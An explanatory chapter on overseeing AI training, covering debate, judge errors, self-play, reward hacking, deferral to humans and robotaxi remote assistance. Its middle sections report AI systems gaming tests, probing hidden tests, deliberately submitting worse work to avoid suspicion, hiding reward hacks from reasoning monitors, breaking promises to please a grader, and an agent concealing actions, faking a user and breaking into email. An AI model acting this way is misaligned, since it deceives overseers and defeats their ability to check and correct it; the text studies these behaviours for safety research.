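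Those results depend on the judge lacking information that the debaters can quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a setup in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. A weak judge that can't follow a proof may also be unable to follow an argument about it.

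Barnes and Christiano described a more basic difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can give an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, so the judge has no dispute small enough to settle. People running a debate also have to choose the rules, such as how long each side may speak and whether software checks quotations. The choice about checking quotations probably mattered a lot in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

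### Mistakes that the judge shares

An AI judge can't catch errors that it would make itself. Suppose the model being trained gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and the judge misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 2 wrong answers get through. If the judge shares the mistaken beliefs behind half of those errors, it misses all 10 of them and 1 of the other 10, so 11 get through. Reinforcement learning then makes the missed errors more common, because they earn full reward and the errors the judge catches don't.

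*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer therefore can't assume that a competitor's model, used as a judge, will make errors independent of those in the model it evaluates.

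The same problem affects critics and debaters. If a model has learned the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a second copy acting as its critic or opponent will miss the error. Human raters share mistakes too. A developer can at least measure an AI judge's errors by testing it on thousands of questions, but only in areas where the answers are known.

### Learning from the result: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

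If a program can check the result, training doesn't need a rater or a judge. Go is the classic example because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without training them on human games.

The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go players. Its network trained on about 30 million positions from games on an internet server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

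AlphaGo Zero replaced imitation with a loop in which the program produces its own teaching material. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

1. For each position, a network gives every possible move a probability **p** and estimates the likely result of the game as a number *v* between −1 (loss) and 1 (win).
2. A search explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by those estimates, and produces new move probabilities **π**. These are usually better than **p**, because the search has looked ahead.
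3. The program plays out a game against itself using **π**, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves toward **π** and *v* moves toward *z*.

Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets for the next version. Nobody has to know a good move, because the search only has to improve on the network's current choice, and the game's final result corrects the network's estimates.

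After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training without human examples. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network with the same design to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but the self-taught network became stronger within a day. In a longer run, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, a program that used much the same algorithm but started from human games, by 89 to 11.

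Imitating human play had helped the program become good quickly, but it also pulled the program toward human habits. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later dropped some of them in favor of its own. A human teacher could not have rewarded those new moves reliably, because a teacher marks down moves that they think are bad. Using the score at the end of the game avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of individual moves.

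Go is unusually well suited to training with less human judgment because its rules are exact, a program can play millions of games at almost no risk, and winning is the whole goal.

### From Go to reasoning in words

DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned from program-checked rewards, but without an opponent or a search. The model wrote several answers to each question, a program marked them, and training compared the answers with each other. If each answer in the group gets a reward *r*, its advantage is

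(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the correct answer. If all 16 answers are wrong or all are right, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

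DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Nobody showed the model how to reason through the problems at that stage. It began writing much longer answers and going back to check its steps, because answers like that were more often correct.

A checker doesn't need to be as skilled as the model it trains. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes great skill, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. Demonstrations limit a model to roughly what people can do, while a model trained on comparisons can improve only as far as people can recognize better work. With a sound checker, the model is limited by what it can find through trial and error, and it must find at least one success to learn from.

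R1-Zero's reward did not account for how readable its reasoning was, so training did not correct its mixing of languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language throughout, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores on reasoning tests. The company also reported that R1 was worse than its general-purpose model, V3, at long conversations, complicated role-playing, calling software functions and writing output in a fixed data format.

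A program can check that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words and spells the dead man's name correctly, but it can't check whether his widow will find it kind. If the developer rewards only what the program can check, the model may produce letters that nobody would want to receive, even though they pass these checks. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* finds that program-checked signals typically have little noise but are limited to areas where something outside the model can establish correctness. Skills from mathematics or programming may still help with other tasks, but tact improves only if something in the training rewards it.

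### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Even in programming, a test is only a stand-in for what the user wants. Suppose a developer gives a program a reward of 1 for passing three tests of whether it sorts a list correctly. A program that sorts any list will earn the reward, but so will a useless one that recognizes the three test lists and prints stored answers.

Hidden tests make cheating harder, but a model that can run code may look for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from recent models. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos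 gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

A model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

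### What the model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what people want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what people want. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, since the model can act on a belief without writing it down. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behavior changed.

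Telling the model what the grader wants would be unreliable, because it might recognize the statement as a test. In one trial, a model concluded that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. So the researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. They then trained the model further on these documents. The documents described only what various parties preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just copy the behavior.

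A change in behavior after this still has two explanations. If a model learns that the grader likes one style of code and starts using it, the model may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style as well. The researchers therefore always gave another party the opposite preference. They trained two copies of the model. In one, the grader wanted style *f* and the developer wanted the alternative, and in the other they swapped. The measure is then

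gap = (how often the first copy uses *f*) − (how often the second copy uses *f*)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that doesn't care about either has a gap near zero. (For the main results on style, the researchers used the difference in log odds, which still works when a style is very common or very rare.)

They applied this to four saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, and the rival parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Covering every combination took 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the three rivals grew during training. The gaps between the rivals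 changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more sensitive to authority in general.

Another test involved honesty, which matters far more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task then turned out to require it. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

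| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. If the late checkpoint had followed the company's leadership, the two figures in the bottom row would have been reversed. The late checkpoint had also broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, which is consistent with it already assuming that graders reward finished tasks. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report.

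To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the smaller effect fits Redwood's own view that the second model had absorbed the cheating only weakly.

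The experiment shows that training with program-checked rewards can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants. It is less clear how far this generalizes. The trend comes from a single training run, and on two of the four main sets of coding tasks the increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain. The o3 checkpoints had also had no safety training, so the 87% is weak evidence of how often a finished product would break a promise. But safety training may not fully solve the problem. A model that has learned only that graders reward honesty scores as well as one that has become honest, but it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

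### Google's misplaced penalty

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google avoids penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why, citing the result of a small training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

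Open and silent cheating earn the same task reward, but such a penalty applies only to open cheating. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and mentioning the shortcut loses 0.8 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than the 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points for an open shortcut but less than the 1 point for a silent one.

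According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model mentioned at least somewhere fell only from 89 to 80, while those it never mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half when it had grown. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence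 that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, though the run was small and no production model came out of it.

Somebody connected a penalty to the wrong part of the output, and the training applied that error throughout the run. The error was human, even though no rater misjudged an answer.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks problems like these could end in disaster. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). At the opening of the lectures, he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and making the important decisions, while people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted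 in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

The argument starts from training, which rewards high scores that a system can earn without caring about the people it works for. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to score well that their designers didn't intend, and people become less able to notice. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano added that systems can already detect when someone is testing them and adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

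He also described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done, set up a fake user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent treated human oversight as an obstacle, but a single case can't show how common such behavior is.

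In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his one-year figures for full speed imply a chance of well over 30% that people lose control once it exists. The forecast therefore depends on separate judgments of how soon superintelligence will arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it.

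In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that powerful AI will change the world over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly and limit what those tools may do. They also expect companies to give AI systems important work only after the systems have done well at less important work. On this view, a system that pursues a high score at the expense of its real task would fail in small ways and lose its users' trust long before it could cause a catastrophe.

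Another objection is that rewarding a behavior doesn't necessarily make a model seek the reward. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 2022 argument by Turner, that a model can reliably earn a high reward without reasoning about the reward at all. Even a model that does seek approval may try to earn it, perhaps by cheating, without trying to take control of the people or systems that grant it.

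Developers can also repair the flaws they find. Christiano agrees that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't expect them to be enough for superintelligence. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

The o3 experiment is most relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their gradual approach works if good behavior on small tasks predicts good behavior on large ones, but a reward-seeking model might behave well on small tasks because it expects somebody to check them. This makes their safeguard less reliable than it sounds. The experiments show models breaking promises and exploiting tests to finish tasks, but this does not establish a 50% chance of takeover. Christiano's probabilities also rest on judgments about the speed of AI progress and the limits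 of human control, which no experiment with present models could settle.

### Where the human work went

When fewer people compare answers, each remaining human decision matters more. If one of InstructGPT's raters ranked an answer wrongly, the mistake affected one ranking out of about 33,000, and random mistakes by different raters partly canceled out. But a loophole in an automated grader rewards the model every time the model exploits it. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to write broken commands because of one rule about which examples to discard.

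People who write principles have to decide in advance what raters used to decide case by case. When Anthropic's researchers chose their 16 principles, they took over some of the discretion that dozens of contractors once had and left the rest to the feedback model. Written principles have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge them, which is hard to do with a rater's private opinions.

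Building tasks takes a lot of effort. As the model improves, people have to keep finding harder problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it always solves. They also have to write graders that accept every correct solution and reject even clever wrong ones, hide the answers from the model, and have someone look for ways to cheat before the model finds them.

Somebody has to watch the training run, since a rising score can mean that the model has got better at fooling the grader. Staff can read samples of the model's work, test checkpoints on problems not used in training, and compare the model's written reasoning with its actions. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training and not only after release. Some of this work is still at an early stage. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring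 which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait instead of penalizing its symptoms.

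## Systems that ask a person for help

An AI system can avoid some mistakes by deferring to a person. For example, a driverless taxi can stop and ask a remote helper whether a lane is closed. Deferring makes the system safer only if it hands over the right cases and the person handles them better than the system would have.

### When it pays to ask

Take a program that approves or rejects insurance claims. For a particular claim, let *s* be the chance that the program gets it wrong, *h* the chance that a human reviewer does, *C* the cost of a mistake, and *k* the cost of asking, which includes the reviewer's time and any delay. Deciding alone costs *sC* on average, and asking costs *hC* + *k*. So the program should ask when

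(s − h) × C > k

If a mistake costs $1,000 and the program errs on 5% of claims like this one, deciding alone costs an average of $50 per claim. If the reviewer errs on 1% and a review costs $5, asking costs an average of $10 + $5 = $15, which saves $35 per claim. With these figures, the program should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1.5%.

If the reviewer errs 6% of the time, asking costs $65 and would be a bad idea even if the reviewer worked for free. The same reviewer could still be useful on other claims, because the rule requires error rates for the case at hand. A reviewer who makes more errors than the program on average may be much better at, say, handwritten letters.

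### Teaching a model to hand over

Research on programs that can decline to answer goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the classic version of the problem, declining carries a fixed penalty, so the program answers whenever it is confident enough, no matter who would take over. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag instead trained models on examples of what people get right and wrong.

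Their model sorts images or texts into categories and has one extra option, "defer". For each training example,

loss = −log q(correct category) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

where q is the probability that the model gives to an option, and the bracket is 1 if the person labeled the example correctly and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the model can lower its loss only by finding the right category. When the person was right, deferring lowers the loss too.

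Mozannar and Sontag proved that, when asking is free, a flexible enough model with enough data will follow the rule above. Suppose a blurry photo has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, and people label such photos correctly 90% of the time. Dividing these three probabilities by their sum, 1.9, gives the best values of q, which are 0.37 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.47 for deferring. Deferring has the highest value, so the model passes the photo to a person.

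A developer could also train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. But the classifier's training then takes no account of the person's abilities. If a small model reads X-rays of both adults and children, and the radiologist is already perfect on adults, all of the model's limited capacity should go to the children's X-rays. An ordinary classifier would divide its capacity between the two groups. In simulations of this kind with very simple models, Mozannar and Sontag's method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing two separately trained models.

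They also tested it on small photos of ten kinds of object, with 50 labels per photo from crowdworkers. To simulate a person, they picked one of those labels at random, which was right 95.2% of the time.

| | Accuracy overall | Share the model kept | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95.2% | – | – |
| Model trained to defer | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

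Deferral raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the person alone and halved the person's work. The remaining photos were the harder half, and the figures imply that people got about 93% of them right. A company that measured its reviewers on ordinary cases would therefore overestimate their accuracy on the cases deferred to them.

An accurate team can still be unfair. In another test, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. For a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the classifier and the moderator by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. Their own method wasn't significantly better on this measure.

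### Why overconfidence defeats deferral

All of this depends on *s*, which the system has to estimate. If the insurance program's real chance of error is 5% but it estimates 0.5%, it will treat the reviewer as less reliable than itself and never ask for help, which wastes $35 per claim. The errors are also hard to discover, because the reviewer never sees the claims that would reveal them.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that doesn't take a model's confidence at face value. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps the steps above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks a person for help. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses practice tasks with known answers. Here is how it could work with 99 practice tasks and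 a target of 90%:

1. For each practice task, record the probability that the model gave to the right step.
2. Rank these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 0.2.
3. On a new task, keep every step with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the new task is of the same kind as the practice tasks, its right step is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 positions among them, so it passes the cutoff at least 90% of the time. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass and the robot asks for help. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead with it.

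An overconfident model often gives the right step a tiny probability. In practice, this lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. Overconfidence then takes up people's time instead of causing accidents, which is preferable.

The guarantee is only an average, though. A robot could keep the right step every time on three-quarters of its tasks and only 60% of the time on the rest, and still meet the 90% target. The method also stops working if the new tasks differ from the practice tasks. A robot calibrated in a tidy laboratory kitchen may be badly overconfident in a real one, where it most needs to ask. The robot also reaches 90% success only if the person picks the right bowl when it asks.

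### The off-switch game

Sometimes the system makes the decision and the person can veto it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyzed when a robot would have a reason to leave that veto in place. The robot's only goal in their model is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to press the off switch.

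Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting is worth the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows U, the human will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot believes U could be either positive or negative.

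For example, suppose an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −15. Acting without asking has an expected value of 8 − 3 = 5. Deferring to a person with perfect judgment has an expected value of 8, because that person blocks the action when it would be harmful.

Now let the judge make the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

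0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 15 = 8 − 11e

This equals 5 when e = 3/11, so deferring is worse than acting once the judge errs more than about 27% of the time. That threshold falls sharply as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action being good, acting is worth 8.75, while deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.48. An overconfident robot would therefore override a fairly good judge, for the same reason that the insurance program never consulted its reviewer.

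The value of deferring also depends on the type of error the judge makes. Deferring is worth 5, the same as acting alone, if the judge approves everything, and 0 if the judge blocks everything.

The result is sometimes taken as a recipe for machines that accept being switched off, but it assumes that the human knows what they want and has enough information to judge the action, and that the robot treats the human's choice as evidence about what is good. If training has instead taught a system to pursue a high score, an off switch is only an obstacle to that goal. The game also assumes that asking has no downside and that switching off is harmless, and neither is true for a car in traffic.

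### How a robotaxi asks for help

Driverless cars are the best public example of large-scale deferral. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle while its software keeps control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job to that of a dispatcher who helps a human truck driver get past an unusual road closure.

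Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the process in its letter to Markey. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the company's system matches it with a helper who has passed a certification test for that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waiting in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. If the helper does answer, the software decides whether to use the advice, and the helper becomes available to other cars. The exchange takes seconds on average.

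Waymo's software may send a request even when it could confidently continue without an answer. That can make sense under the deferral rule, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and a helper needs only a few seconds to respond.

When a Motional car needs help, it stops, describes the situation to a human helper and proposes a plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. If that fails, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody to it.

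The companies differ most on remote driving. The delays in this table come from the letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarizes the investigation. They include only the time a signal takes to travel, not the time a person needs to look and answer.

| Company | What a remote helper can do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No figure |
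| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from car to helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car a short way or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
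| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Tesla's helpers can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and other options have failed. This lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo's tool for the same problem is more limited. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained helper can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped driving on freeways in November, so the tool may have been needed less lately.

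Markey's office argues that the delays expose serious risks. Research it cites suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Even at 10 mph, a car covers more than four feet in that time, so the lack of a figure from Tesla matters. The argument is weaker when the helper gives advice instead of driving. If the helper takes several seconds to answer, the extra tenth of a second from being in the Philippines hardly matters, and no research has established what delay would be unsafe.

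Helpers are also too slow to prevent most collisions, however good the connection. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). A helper in Michigan became involved only after the crash. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the helper called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

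### How much help the cars need

On February 17, 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one helper for every 43 vehicles. About half of the helpers were in the Philippines. The team that deals with collisions and the police was entirely in the United States.

These figures allow a rough upper limit on the amount of help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week. So even if the helpers worked without a break, each ride took less than 1.8 minutes of their time on average. That is too little for them to drive the cars remotely for most of a typical trip, but it would be enough for several short questions per ride. We can't tell from these figures how many questions there were.

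All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often helpers intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said the raw count of requests wasn't material because the software resolves most of them itself. It also said that requests per mile had fallen significantly over time. Motional gave a breakdown of its remote interactions but no total. The share involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026.

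Waymo is right that the raw count of requests doesn't measure driving failures, since a car may only be asking whether its back seat is clean. But the company could publish separate figures for requests, answers that reached the car in time, and answers that changed what the car did. Markey had asked for nearly the same figures, including the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan.

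Even good figures on help requests would not be enough to show how safe the cars are. Markey's office reasonably treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than they look, but under the deferral rule, a car that asks often may be more careful than one that seldom asks. Requests per mile can fall because the software has improved or because the developer has made it more willing to proceed without help. To tell which, we would also need to know how often the cars make mistakes without asking.

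### The Austin school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, reports that a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

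An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

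At first, the software behaved as a deferring system should. It correctly stopped and asked a person a sensible question. The person's answer then led it to pass illegally.

Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had shown the helper an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The helper was in Michigan, so the event isn't evidence about the overseas staff, who hold Philippine licenses. Four other cars had time to pass the bus before the helper answered, so a lag of a fraction of a second is an unlikely cause. The helper may have misjudged the picture. Waymo assesses helpers on correctness and handling time, which can conflict, but nobody has shown that time pressure played a part here.

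The event is harder to reconcile with the companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. It gave the example of a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

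A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, since a cyclist is either there or not. It is much harder to check the answer to a question that the software asked because its own evidence was unclear. Suppose that the software puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and that helpers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

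(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

A system that trusts its helpers would now be nearly sure that the way was clear. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't explained how its software weighs a helper's answer. Still, the calculation suggests that weighing the chance of a mistake against its harm would be a better safeguard than general assurances. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, a 2.3% chance of doing so is far too high, and the car should keep waiting or ask a second helper. A second opinion would help less if both helpers were looking at the same unclear picture.

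Markey had also asked about any crash, near miss or disengagement that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had experienced no such crash or near miss. Waymo treated its answer as confidential in its letter, which came five weeks after the Austin event.

Waymo's cars also passed school buses because of problems with their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off while its signals were still on. Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pickup and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem, and Waymo refused.

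Investigations continued after the software update. The NTSB added to its investigation a March 25 incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370 (2026). In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

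The inquiry doesn't establish that the update failed, and public accounts don't show how many of the later incidents involved a helper. That number matters because if the software caused most of them, Waymo has to fix the software, and more careful helpers would make little difference. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause for the January event. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

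### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a helper a confirmation request. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests came in faster than helpers could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply on streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

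Sharing a few helpers among many cars works well as long as the cars need help at different times. If 40 of 70 helpers are busy on average and requests arrive independently, the number of busy helpers will usually stay within about 13 of that average (two standard deviations, at √40 ≈ 6.3 each) and will almost never reach 70. A power failure makes the requests arrive together, and the 30 spare helpers are soon busy too. If each request takes half a minute, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. At 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes.

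A robotaxi waiting for help can also delay others. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car as a separate case.

In the deferral rule, a surge in requests raises *k*, the cost of asking, because each request delays all the others. In the insurance example, asking saved $40 in mistakes and cost $5. If a backlog raised the cost to $45, the program should decide alone. Waymo's remedy follows the same logic. The confirmation requests date from its early days, when the fleet was small, and the company said it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions,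 when the software may be more likely to make mistakes. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, which is encouraging evidence that the software can manage, but Waymo didn't say how many of those crossings involved a helper.

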